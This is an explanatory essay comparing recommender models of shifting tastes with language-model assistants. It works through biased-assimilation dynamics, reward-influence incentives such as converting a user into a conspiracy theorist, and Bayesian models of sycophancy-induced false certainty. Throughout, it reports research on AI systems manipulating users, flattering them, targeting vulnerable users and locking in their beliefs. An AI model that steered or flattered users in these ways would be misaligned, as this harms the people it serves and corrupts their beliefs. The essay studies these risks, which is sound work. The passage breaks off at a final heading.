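# What Recommender Models of Changing Preferences Can Predict about Language-Model Assistants

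## How recommender models represent changing tastes, and how an assistant differs

A recommender system is software that chooses a few films, songs, articles or products to show a person from a very large stock. YouTube, Netflix and TikTok all depend on one. The standard methods treat the person's tastes as fixed. They assume that there is a true rating the person would give each film, and they try to estimate it. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, find this assumption in the classic methods and in most of the later neural networks. It is a strong assumption, since people pick up tastes from what they watch and listen to. Since the late 2010s, researchers have therefore built small mathematical models that drop it. In these models, each recommendation slightly changes the person's tastes, and the next recommendation has to suit the changed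 tastes.

The arrangement is a feedback loop, in which the system responds to the user's state and its response changes that state. Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models (programs that learn to write text from vast amounts of it), may form the same kind of loop, since they respond to what a user wants or believes and the response may change it. But an assistant differs greatly from a film recommender, and whether the recommender models' predictions apply to assistants depends on which assumptions those predictions require.

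### A film recommender in two numbers

A recommender picks from a fixed set of items called its catalogue. The models represent a user's tastes as a short list of numbers, the preference vector, and each item as a list of the same length. If the lists have only two numbers, the first for horror and the second for comedy, a pure horror film is q = (1, 0), and a viewer who loves comedy and rather likes horror might be p = (0.5, 0.87). The viewer's affinity for the film, which is how much they like it, is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. In this example, the affinity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.5.

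Both lists have length one when drawn as arrows, so affinity equals the cosine of the angle between them and always lies between −1 and 1. An affinity of 0.5 means that viewer and film are 60 degrees apart. Real systems use many more numbers, which seldom have clear labels like "horror". Matrix factorisation looks for user and item vectors whose inner products best reproduce the known ratings, then uses those vectors to fill in the missing ones.

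The description so far treats the viewer's preferences as fixed. Modelling how they change requires an update rule, a formula for how the viewer's state changes after each item. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) takes its two-step rule from a 2019 model of opinion polarisation by Hązła and colleagues. The rule expresses biased assimilation, the idea that people move toward content they already like and away from content they already dislike.

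p′ = p + η (p·q) q

new p = p′ / ‖p′‖

The first line adds the item q to the preference vector, weighted by the affinity p·q and by a step size η (eta), which sets how impressionable the viewer is. The second line rescales the result to length one. With η = 0.1, one showing of the horror film moves our viewer 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 toward horror, to (0.55, 0.87), and rescaling brings this to (0.54, 0.84). The horror value has gone up, and the comedy value has gone down although nobody showed the viewer a comedy. In this model only the direction of the vector matters, so a stronger taste for one thing automatically means a weaker relative taste for everything else.

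### The same film, again and again

Now let the recommender show that one film in every round. Split the preference vector into a part that points along q, of length cos θ, and a part at right angles to it, of length sin θ, where θ is the angle between viewer and film. The update adds η cos θ to the part along q, which multiplies that part by 1 + η. It leaves the other part alone. Rescaling multiplies both parts by the same number, so it cannot affect their ratio. That ratio, sin θ over cos θ, is the tangent of the angle, and so in each round

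tan θ (next round) = tan θ (this round) / (1 + η)

After t rounds the tangent is its starting value divided by (1 + η)^t, so it quickly approaches zero and the viewer's taste converges on the film.

The formula printed in Dean and Morgenstern's Proposition 1 differs from the one here because, for a constant step size, it is missing a factor of two in the exponent. They track 1/(p·q)² − 1, the squared tangent, and their proof correctly shows that it shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² per round.

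For our viewer the tangent starts at 1.73. After ten rounds at η = 0.1 it is 1.73 / 2.59 = 0.67, which corresponds to an affinity of about 0.83. After twenty it is 0.26, and the affinity is about 0.97. The vector is by then roughly (0.97, 0.25). Someone who mainly liked comedy is a horror fan with a residual soft spot for jokes. (If viewers grow less impressionable with time, so that the step size falls like one over the number of rounds, they still converge, though the tangent then falls as a power of the number of rounds and no longer exponentially.)

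If a viewer instead starts at (−0.5, 0.87), with an affinity for horror of −0.5, the weight in the update is negative, so the film pushes the viewer away. The affinity falls to −0.54 after one round, −0.83 after ten and −0.97 after twenty. The numbers are the same as before with the sign reversed, and the viewer ends up at the opposite pole, −q. A viewer with an affinity of exactly zero never moves.

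This recoil may be the least lifelike part of the rule, and it depends most on which psychological effect the model assumes. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) keeps the same inner-product rating but includes an update based on the mere-exposure effect, the finding that familiarity tends to breed liking. Under that update, the preferences of a viewer who keeps getting the same item converge on it. The two rules are both plausible, and they agree about a viewer who starts out mildly liking the item but can make opposite predictions about one who starts out disliking it.

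### Good ratings from a changed viewer

Designers usually want a recommender to earn high ratings. Dean and Morgenstern measure how far it falls short by its regret: in each round, take the best possible affinity, 1, minus the affinity that the system actually got, and add these shortfalls up over all rounds. They prove that a recommender which repeats any single item that the viewer likes even slightly has constant regret. The total stops growing, however long the run. For a constant step size the ceiling is (1 + η)² / (η² + 2η) times (1/a² − 1), where a is the starting affinity. (This too follows their proof; the printed constant has a slip.)

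In the film example, the ceiling is about 17, and the shortfalls add up to about 4.5. If the viewer's tastes were fixed, the same film shown a thousand times would fall short by 0.5 each time, for a total of 500. The recommender's excellent record therefore comes entirely from the viewer changing to suit the film, not from the recommender finding the right film.

The system also needs to know very little about the viewer. In Dean and Morgenstern's method, it picks two items that point in opposite directions, without knowing which one the viewer likes, and shows one of them for a while. If the noisy ratings add up to a positive number, it keeps showing that item, and otherwise it switches to the other. With noise as large as the affinities (0.5 for both), their formula sets aside about seven rounds for exploration in a run of a thousand, and regret grows only with the logarithm of the run's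 length. In a poster on the same work, Dean and Morgenstern conclude that high ratings are easy to get under these dynamics, as long as the catalogue contains opposites.

Earlier work on the rule studied mass media, where everyone sees the same items and the population splits toward two opposite poles. Personalised recommendation removes this split because each viewer moves toward their own item. But when a catalogue has far fewer items than viewers, many different viewers end up with the tastes of the nearest available item, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. Suppose a horror film is at 0 degrees and a comedy is at 90, and each viewer is shown the nearer of the two. Viewers who start at 10, 25 and 40 degrees all end up at 0, and viewers who start at 50 and 70 end up at 90. The viewers at 40 and 50 degrees started with very similar tastes but end up at right angles to each other.

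### Leaving the viewer alone

Because high ratings are so easy to get in this model, Dean and Morgenstern propose another goal, keeping tastes where they began. They score each round by the inner product of the viewer's current vector with the initial one. Always showing the film closest to the viewer fails on this measure. Unless that film matches the viewer exactly, their tastes move toward it, and the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

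Random mixing does much better. Suppose one film lies 30 degrees to the left of the viewer's tastes and another lies 30 degrees to the right. If the system tosses a coin each time to choose between them, the two pulls cancel on average and the viewer's tastes stay in the middle. More generally, let Σ be the average of q qᵀ over the random draw, where q is an item's vector and q qᵀ is the table of products of its entries with one another. With high probability, tastes settle on the dominant eigenvector of Σ, which is the direction that Σ stretches most. The designer therefore chooses the odds so that this direction matches the viewer's initial tastes.

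In the coin-toss case, Σ stretches the viewer's direction by cos² 30° = 0.75 and the direction at right angles by only 0.25, so the viewer's direction dominates. If the films are 45 degrees to either side, the two numbers are equal and nothing holds the viewer's tastes in place. If the films are further out, the viewer's tastes drift toward the direction at right angles. The catalogue must therefore be rich enough that the viewer's tastes lie among the items on offer, and fairly close to them. The step size must also shrink over time, because otherwise each new film keeps shifting the viewer's tastes. And the designer must know the viewer's initial tastes, which ratings can reveal only under certain conditions. Where all this holds, regret on the new measure grows only logarithmically.

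### Theorems about a model

Dean and Morgenstern proved theorems about a rule for how tastes change, without studying any viewers, so their results apply to people only to the extent that people follow the rule. They list several ways in which people may not. Tastes may change for reasons unrelated to recommendations. What people click on or rate highly may not be what they want. People also get bored, which pushes their tastes away from the repeated item and so works against the loop.

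Other papers use different rules for how preferences change. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) gives each user an inherent profile that keeps a set weight in the update, so the user's preferences stay partly tied to where they started. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models confirmation bias with a bell-shaped influence function that depends on the person's prior beliefs. That proposal dates from September 2026, so the field has evidently not settled on a rule.

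Recommender research has done little to test its models of changing tastes. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these models and found that researchers mostly use them to anticipate effects on society or to design against those effects. Far fewer use them to measure how strongly real systems and users shape one another. One exception it mentions, a 2023 test by Leqi and colleagues, found that the common assumption that each kind of item gives a fixed reward does not hold. That result is a reason to want a model of changing tastes, but it doesn't favour biased assimilation over other models of how tastes change.

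Three predictions from this literature bear on assistants. The first is amplification, in which a taste or belief grows because the system keeps responding to it in kind. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) describes this effect, as when a viewer's interest narrows toward whatever the recommender shows. The second is drift toward easy-to-satisfy preferences, in which users come to want what the system can easily or reliably supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that training a recommender for long-term engagement gives it an incentive to cause this drift. The third is loss of reachability, in which a user can no longer obtain some item through any action open to them. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) makes this precise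 by testing whether any permitted change to the user's ratings would lead the system to recommend the item.

### Four differences

An assistant writes its answers and gives reasons for them. It reads what the user types, whereas a recommender reads ratings, and its weights usually do not change while people use it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, emphasize this comparison between social-media feeds and assistants. They suspect that the assistant's feedback loop is tighter, but this is their hypothesis about the design of such systems, and they have not measured it.

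In the film model, what happens to the viewer depends on where the items lie. Mode collapse requires a catalogue with fewer items than users, and randomising is a way to work with imperfect items. An assistant has no such catalogue. It writes its answers, so it can change the emphasis, find a new justification or reword the old one to suit the conversation. If it can match a user closely enough, it might even write an item with q = p in the notation above, which would score perfectly on both of Dean and Morgenstern's goals.

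The update rule does not represent reasons. An item affects the viewer only through a single number, the affinity, so two films with the same vector have the same effect, however good the reasons for liking either one. While the same item repeats, the sign of the affinity never changes, so a viewer who starts at −0.5 for horror will never come to like it by seeing more of it. An assistant can ask what the viewer has against horror and answer the objection. As Li and colleagues point out, the user's acceptance or resistance then shapes the next answer. An argument may persuade a person who at first rejected a view, and the film model cannot represent that change.

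An assistant also gets a different kind of feedback than a recommender does. Dean and Morgenstern's recommender receives one noisy number per round, so it cannot distinguish two viewers who give a film the same poor rating, even if one found it too frightening and the other too tame. An assistant's user can explain the reason, unprompted or when asked, and often mentions worries and relationships too. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds signals that users may not know they are giving, such as which topics they avoid, which phrasings they accept or ask the assistant to redo, and how long they stay. Li and colleagues note that the signals that improve advice also make it easier to repeat a framing the user already accepts or to identify what the user is sensitive about.

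A textbook recommender revises its estimate of the user after every rating. A language-model assistant's weights, the numbers its developers set by training, normally stay fixed and the same for all users once it is in use. The assistant can still adapt in two ways. Within a conversation, it responds to everything said so far. Across conversations, it may have persistent memory, which is information about a user that it stores and uses later. Li and colleagues distinguish these two processes from changes to the weights, and their argument does not require the weights to change.

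*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that gives each user two vectors, one for long-term preferences and one for the current session. The system updates the vectors from the user's feedback, while the language model's weights stay fixed. On a benchmark of mathematics and coding tasks spread over several sessions, it mainly reduced user effort and the number of runs that timed out, with little change in accuracy. The vectors resemble the film recommender's preference vector, but they influence which stored preferences the model reads, and the model still writes the answer.

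A model with fixed weights can still be biased towards agreeing with its users. Before release, developers usually put a model through preference training, in which it learns from human judgements of which answers are better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People sometimes judge an answer better because it agrees with them, and Li and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that such training can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. The resulting fault is called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not that is warranted. Sycophancy changes the loop in a way the film model leaves out. A recommender must find out at least roughly what a viewer likes before it can feed that taste back to them, but a sycophantic assistant can feed back a stranger's opinion in its first reply because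 the stranger has just stated it.

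## The view that the feedback loop alone produces the effects

The film model's predictions might carry over to assistants even though an assistant has no catalogue and two numbers can't describe a user's mind. On this view, the vectors were a convenient way to represent a more general feedback loop. A system earns a user's approval, its output changes the user, and the changed user then judges its next output. If some of the possible changes make the user approve more readily, a system that gets better at earning approval will also get better at causing those changes. This holds whether the change is in a taste for horror, a political belief or a mood.

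Researchers who study the incentives of AI systems reached this view through causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers a program that selects content to get clicks. The program has an incentive to control users' opinions because the content influences their opinions, which in turn influence their clicks. A more emotional user, for example, may be easier to predict and so may click more. Opinion is a single point in the diagram, and the argument assumes nothing about what it contains. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a criterion for such incentives that can be checked on the diagram alone, without numbers.

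Such a diagram can only rule out an incentive or show that one is possible. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that for an incentive to be real, the system must be able to change the user, and the change must raise its reward. Both conditions can hold, at least in simulation. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a recommender that learned by trial and error to polarise its simulated users early on, so that later recommendations catering to the polarisation succeeded more consistently.

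### Whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, take the argument from recommenders to assistants. (Carroll also led the 2022 work on recommenders and induced preference shifts.) They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the chance of each next situation, and a reward function R that scores every step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a whole family of them and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

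M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Θ (capital theta) is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T now gives the next cognitive state as well as the next situation, so an action can change the person. Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action in the same situation may score 10 in one cognitive state and −100 in another.

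The film viewer fits this scheme: θ is their preference vector, T contains the biased-assimilation rule, and R_θ is the affinity. But the scheme fits just as well if θ is a person's web of beliefs after an hour of arguing with an assistant.

Once judgements can change, "maximise total reward" no longer has a single meaning, because somebody has to decide whose judgement counts at each step. The real-time objective scores each step as the person judges it at that moment, and the initial-reward objective scores every step as the person would have judged it at the start:

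real-time reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(step H−1)

initial reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₀(step 1) + … + R_θ₀(step H−1)

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. The two sums can differ widely. A thousand showings of the horror film earn more than 995 points when each is scored by the viewer's preferences at the time, but 500 when all are scored by the viewer's preferences on the first day.

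### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. The natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he were to become a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see it. The following table uses the full set of scores that Carroll and colleagues give for a second story, which they call mathematically identical.

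| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward and shows the material at every step. The first showing scores −100 because Bob still judges it as his natural self. It also converts him, so every later showing scores 100, and the total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1). Doing nothing throughout scores 10H. Inaction gives a higher total over two steps (20 against 0), but influence gives a higher total over any longer horizon, such as three steps (100 against 30) or ten (800 against 100).

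The exact scores matter less than one might expect. Let the first showing cost c, each later one earn g, and each step of inaction earn n. Influence wins when −c + g(H − 1) > nH, which rearranges to

H > (c + g) / (g − n), provided that g is larger than n.

With Bob's numbers, the threshold is 200/90, or about 2.2. If the natural Bob hated the material ten times as much, the threshold would be 1100/90, or about 12.2, and the system would need thirteen steps. A stronger objection from Bob only increases the number of steps needed before influencing him yields a net gain.

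One might reply that the natural Bob should object to conversion in proportion to the horizon, so that converting him is never optimal. Carroll and colleagues point out that the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two would escalate without end.

They prove a more general theorem for cases with finitely many situations, no randomness, and two cognitive states, the second of which is permanent. If the changed person can yield a higher long-run average reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, then every optimal policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation) changes the person when the horizon is long enough. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because doing nothing restores him, but the arithmetic above settles his case.

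The changed person doesn't even have to welcome the influence. In another of their examples, a person gives the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for interfering, but after an interference gives 25 and 20. Both versions of the person prefer that the system do nothing, by 5 points. Over five steps, inaction earns 25. Interfering four times and stopping at the last step earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The system gains by making the person score more generously, which is close to the simplest form of the drift toward easy-to-satisfy preferences. The result assumes that points from the two versions of the person are worth the same, which Carroll and colleagues regard as contested.

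Whether the influence is bad is a separate question. A second story, about Diana, has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but she is glad of the nudges once she has started exercising. Many readers who want the system to leave Bob alone will want it to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

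### Locked into the first judgement

Under the initial-reward objective, a system gains nothing by changing Bob's judgement, because only his first judgement counts, but it can still keep him a conspiracy theorist. If Bob starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracy material at every step. Even if he later lost the belief, the best policy would still be to show him the material, which would convert him back. The objective has no term for keeping Bob a believer. He remains one because the objective scores each showing by his initial judgement, so the best policy is to keep showing him the material.

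Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their example for assistants is a therapy chatbot with a user named Charlie. The developers train a reward model (a program that predicts a person's ratings) on Charlie's current preferences, then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations to get high predicted ratings. If Charlie endorses unhealthy thought patterns when they collect his preferences, the chatbot may go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model now and then may not help, since a person who is already locked in may ask for more of the same.

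The objective can also push people away from where they began. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves Derek's initial preferences coaxes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek, once a poet, rates each step at −10 points.

Current assistants have some trouble noticing that people have changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on months of generated conversation in which the user's preferences shift after life events, and every model chose the outdated preference more often than chance errors would predict. But this is a failure to infer the change, and it would occur even in a system with no incentive to prevent change. The hypothesis that assistants lock in views through some other route is separate and doesn't depend on this objective.

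### From recommenders to preference-trained assistants

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to collect more reward. For a recommender trained this way, the reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click comes from the user in their current state, so the match with the real-time objective is fairly direct.

For language models, the match depends on what counts as a step. If each step is one token (a word or piece of a word), then preference training resembles a final-reward objective, which scores everything as the person judges it at the end. Raters judge an answer only after reading it, so an answer that wins them over as they read is scored by people it has already won over. With Bob's numbers, converting him scores higher than inaction under final reward at a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob gives 100 and the natural Bob gives only 10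 for inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be understood this way, since training may push a model to win raters over by flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out.

If each step is a whole answer, the same training resembles a myopic objective, which counts only the next reward. A myopic system leaves the natural Bob alone because converting him loses 100 points today. The two readings of one training method therefore lead to opposite predictions for Bob, and Carroll and colleagues present both as rough correspondences. They say these correspondences assume that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that everyone's state changes by the same rules, and that training covers enough of the possible states. Where these assumptions fail, they expect the learned reward to be a jumble of judgements from different people and moments,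 and they think it would probably still reward some undesirable influence.

Another difficulty is that the judgements in ordinary preference training come from paid annotators rather than from the people who later use the assistant. Carroll and colleagues note that the direct incentive is then to influence the annotator. An assistant trained this way may well flatter its users too, but the feedback loop that rewarded the flattery ran through other people, unlike the one in the film model.

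The feedback loop would include the user if the user rated every reply and the developer trained the model to maximise the total rating over a whole conversation. That would be close to the real-time objective, and in 2024 Carroll and colleagues were not aware that it was common practice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user ratings and found that the models learned to target vulnerable users.

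### Short and long horizons

Since converting Bob increases total reward only at horizons above two steps, a developer might keep the horizon short. Researchers disagreed about this advice, and Carroll and colleagues explain why both sides had a point. A longer horizon lets training discover influence that takes many steps, and it allows time for later gains to make up for reward lost while influencing the user. But it also counts later losses in the total. Clickbait increases reward at a horizon of one step because the user clicks. The user then becomes disillusioned and engages less, so a system with a longer horizon avoids it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

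Influence can also be the better choice only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, doing nothing yields 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then yields 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the points per step eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice at every horizon from 6 to 15 steps and at no other. In another case, it is better at every odd horizon and at no even one, though such a case is unlikely to arise in practice.

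A developer who wants a system with a short horizon may not get one. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one item at a time by its predicted effect on a long-run measure, such as the length of the viewing session. They show that if its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like a system trained with a long horizon. By the same reasoning, an assistant that picked single answers by how likely the user was to return the next day would not be short-sighted.

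### An incentive without a size

The argument so far concerns what an objective rewards. In the DR-MDP, an incentive for influence exists when every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system. Training may never produce an optimal policy, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether current recommenders learn harmful long-term strategies.

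The analysis can also err in the other direction. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the content system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, so that changing people's opinions no longer increases its reward. The analysis classified this design as safe based on its diagram, but *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that, on one plausible reading, such a system may still adapt its choices to how its content influences people, and so steer them toward a goal.

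The incentive argument gives no size or speed for any effect. Bob converts in one step because Carroll and colleagues wrote the example that way, and they describe their examples as proofs that failures can exist. The DR-MDP theorem would hold equally well if the change took a thousand steps. The film model, by contrast, predicts the viewer's affinity after any number of rounds for a given step size, and an experiment could show the prediction to be wrong. The incentive argument's lack of sizes and speeds is a practical problem for anyone who wants to limit influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in total and another on the shift in a single step, and enforcing either requires measurements that the argument cannot supply.

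The claim that the user's inner state doesn't matter is also weaker than it looks. The inequality above requires g to be larger than n, so the system must be able to bring about some state that then yields higher scores. Whether conversation can produce such a state in a real person depends on how people respond to being talked to, which the framework takes as given. The loop alone doesn't determine whether users become easier or harder to please, since the clickbait user is also in a loop with a system that seeks their approval, and that loop makes them harder to please.

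The argument also does not show that a short list of numbers can describe a user. Θ can be anything, so a DR-MDP can represent a user with two numbers or with a full biography. The more specific predictions need further assumptions. Mode collapse needs the small catalogue, and reachability requires the user to have actions of their own, whereas only the system acts in a DR-MDP. The argument best supports amplification and drift toward easy-to-satisfy preferences, as effects that an objective may reward.

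Nobody appears to defend applying a specific rule for updating preference vectors, such as biased assimilation, to assistants unchanged. Carroll and colleagues make no such claim. The closest borrowing is *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which gives each chatbot user a hidden preference vector and picks from a finite catalogue of personas, but keeps the vector fixed throughout the session. Li and colleagues, who match feeds to assistants stage by stage, offer no formula for how the user's preferences change.

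## The view that conversation changes beliefs through evidence

A user who asks an assistant whether vaccines are safe hears claims, for instance that a new study found no link with autism. A claim can be true or false, and it can count for or against what the user already thinks. The film model represents neither property. The alternative is to treat the user as someone who weighs evidence. On hearing a claim, they compare how likely they would be to hear it if their view were right with how likely if it were wrong, and they shift their confidence by the ratio. Bayes' rule gives a formula for this, which the argument from incentives lacked.

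This view has much in its favor. The same sentence changes people's beliefs by different amounts depending on how much they trust the speaker, and Bayes' rule represents trust as the listener's estimate of how often the speaker would say the sentence even if it were false. The view also doesn't require users to be biased, because someone who reasons perfectly can still reach badly wrong conclusions if somebody else chooses which evidence they see.

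### One round of conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to explain why some people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. The question in the model has two possible answers. In the paper's example, vaccines are either safe, which is the truth, or dangerous. Each round has four steps.

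1. The user states a view. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 60% of such rounds and says the opposite in the rest.
2. The bot draws some fresh facts, two in the simulations, which one can picture as the day's headlines. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic reply makes whichever report will most strengthen the view that the user has just stated, and it may be an invention. Each reply is sycophantic with probability π.
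4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The bot only validates the latest statement and does not aim to convince her of anything in particular, so any lasting conviction is a by-product.

The first user that Chandra and colleagues consider is naive and takes every reply to be impartial. For her, step 4 is

new odds on "dangerous" = old odds × P(report if dangerous) / P(report if safe)

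An alarming report multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. A user who starts undecided, with odds of 1, has odds of 1.5ⁿ after hearing n more alarming reports than reassuring ones. At n = 11, that is about 86 to 1, or 98.9% confidence. At n = 12, it is about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, so an undecided user has to hear twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

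This rarely happens with an impartial bot. On average, six in ten of its reports are reassuring, so the chance that the reassuring reports ever fall twelve behind the others is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

Now suppose every reply is sycophantic. The undecided user says "dangerous" with probability one half. She then hears an alarming report, which makes her 60% sure, so she is more likely than not to say "dangerous" again. If she keeps saying it, she becomes 69% sure, then 77%. The facts have no effect on this process, so by symmetry half of all users end up certain of the truth and half certain of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion each user expressed first, which is a little too strong. That first opinion makes a user only 60% sure, and with their numbers it matches the final belief in about 74% of conversations.

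### False certainty in the simulations

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They did this for both kinds of bot and both kinds of user:

| | Bot may invent facts | Bot may state only truths |
|---|---|---|
| User takes replies as impartial | False certainty rises with π, is above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1, and reaches 0.5 at π = 1 | Lower overall, but rises with π and is above the baseline from π = 0.1 |
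| User suspects sycophancy | Much lower; above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and declining from 0.6 | Also low, but rises with π and is above the baseline from π = 0.2 |

To separate sycophancy from unreliability, they also simulated a bot that invents reports at random, regardless of what the user said. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every π above zero, because the user's next message does not reinforce a random invention.

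A naive user who is sure enough of the danger mentions it every round. Sycophantic replies never reassure her and impartial ones do so six times in ten, so she hears a reassuring report in a fraction 0.6 × (1 − π) of rounds. When π exceeds 1/6, that fraction is below one half, so her false belief sustains itself and grows on average. If π is lower, the impartial replies eventually correct her, though her confidence in the danger may pass 99% first.

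Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues to estimate that π is between 50% and 70% in leading models, which would be far above 1/6. The estimate is rough. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that the same study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases but a switch from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure is π, the chance that a reply picks the most flattering evidence available.

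Even a bot restricted to true statements can lead users to a false belief. When a convinced user says "dangerous", a sycophantic bot can reply with an alarming fact if at least one of its two facts is alarming, which has probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. So 64% of these replies are alarming, although only 40% of the facts are. The false belief then sustains itself once π exceeds 5/12, or about 0.42. If every reply is sycophantic and the conversation goes on indefinitely, about 15% of undecided users will at some point be 99% sure of the falsehood.

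Chandra and colleagues limited their simulation to two facts for convenience. With five facts to choose from, the bot could find an alarming one 92% of the time. An assistant that can search the web has far more than five, so the simulation probably overstates how well the remedy works.

### The user who suspects

The suspicious user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and each round she updates her beliefs about both π and vaccines. On average, she learns the bot's true π. If π is moderate, she rightly gives the replies some weight, and they sometimes mislead her. If π is high, she notices that the replies follow whatever she says and stops giving them weight, so her belief about vaccines stays close to 50–50. The rate of false certainty therefore rises and then falls as π increases.

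The bot that states only facts misleads the user more often than the one that makes things up, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting among real facts is harder to detect. They compare the user to a judge in a well-known result from economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by strategically choosing what to present, even if the judge knows the strategy. They also cite two men whose cases reached the press, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who both kept spiralling after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy.

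The suspicious user's risk is small and bounded. She is right about how the bot works and unsure only of π. Since vaccines are in fact safe, her odds on "dangerous" cannot rise on average across the values of π she considers possible. They start at 1, so they can reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. If they did so more often, the average would exceed 1. The naive user has no such limit, and her odds can reach 99 in up to half of conversations. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but most of the damage in the simulations comes from her false assumption about the source, which she cannot revise in the model.

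In response to the worry that the effects are small, Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They conclude that developers should reduce sycophancy itself, because making bots truthful and warning users each solve only part of the problem.

### Two groups, from different causes

The vector rule and the Bayesian rule have nearly the same arithmetic. Under the vector rule, each repeat of a film multiplies the ratio of the viewer's taste for it to their other tastes by 1 + η, where η is the step size. Under the Bayesian rule, each alarming report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the ratio and the odds grow equally fast when η = 0.5. Both models can also split a population of undecided or mixed users into two groups that move apart.

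The causes of division differ, though. Dean and Morgenstern's viewers divide because the same item attracts some and repels others. Chandra and colleagues' naive users all react to a report in the same direction. An alarming report pushes even those who were sure of the opposite toward "dangerous", so these users divide only because the bot tells different people different things.

When people with opposite views read the same messages, the vector rule predicts that they move apart, while the naive Bayesian model predicts that they move in the same direction. An experiment of this kind can't perfectly distinguish the two models, because a Bayesian who distrusts the source can also move the other way, and Chandra and colleagues cite work in which rational reasoners with different assumptions polarise on shared evidence. Experiments on persuasion by assistants have begun to provide such comparisons.

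Only the Bayesian model includes a true answer, so only in that model can a change of mind be a correction. Under Dean and Morgenstern's second goal, keeping people where they started, an assistant that talked someone out of an error would have caused a loss. That goal may be reasonable for tastes in films, but it is an odd one for beliefs about vaccines, which can be false.

Chance also plays a different role in the two models. A fixed film always affects a given viewer in the same way, whereas two identical users of the same bot can end with opposite convictions because of random differences in the early rounds. To correct the problem in the film model, the designer changes the mix of items. In the Bayesian model, the designer can lower π or forbid the bot from making things up, and the user can learn to discount what the bot says.

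### What people do

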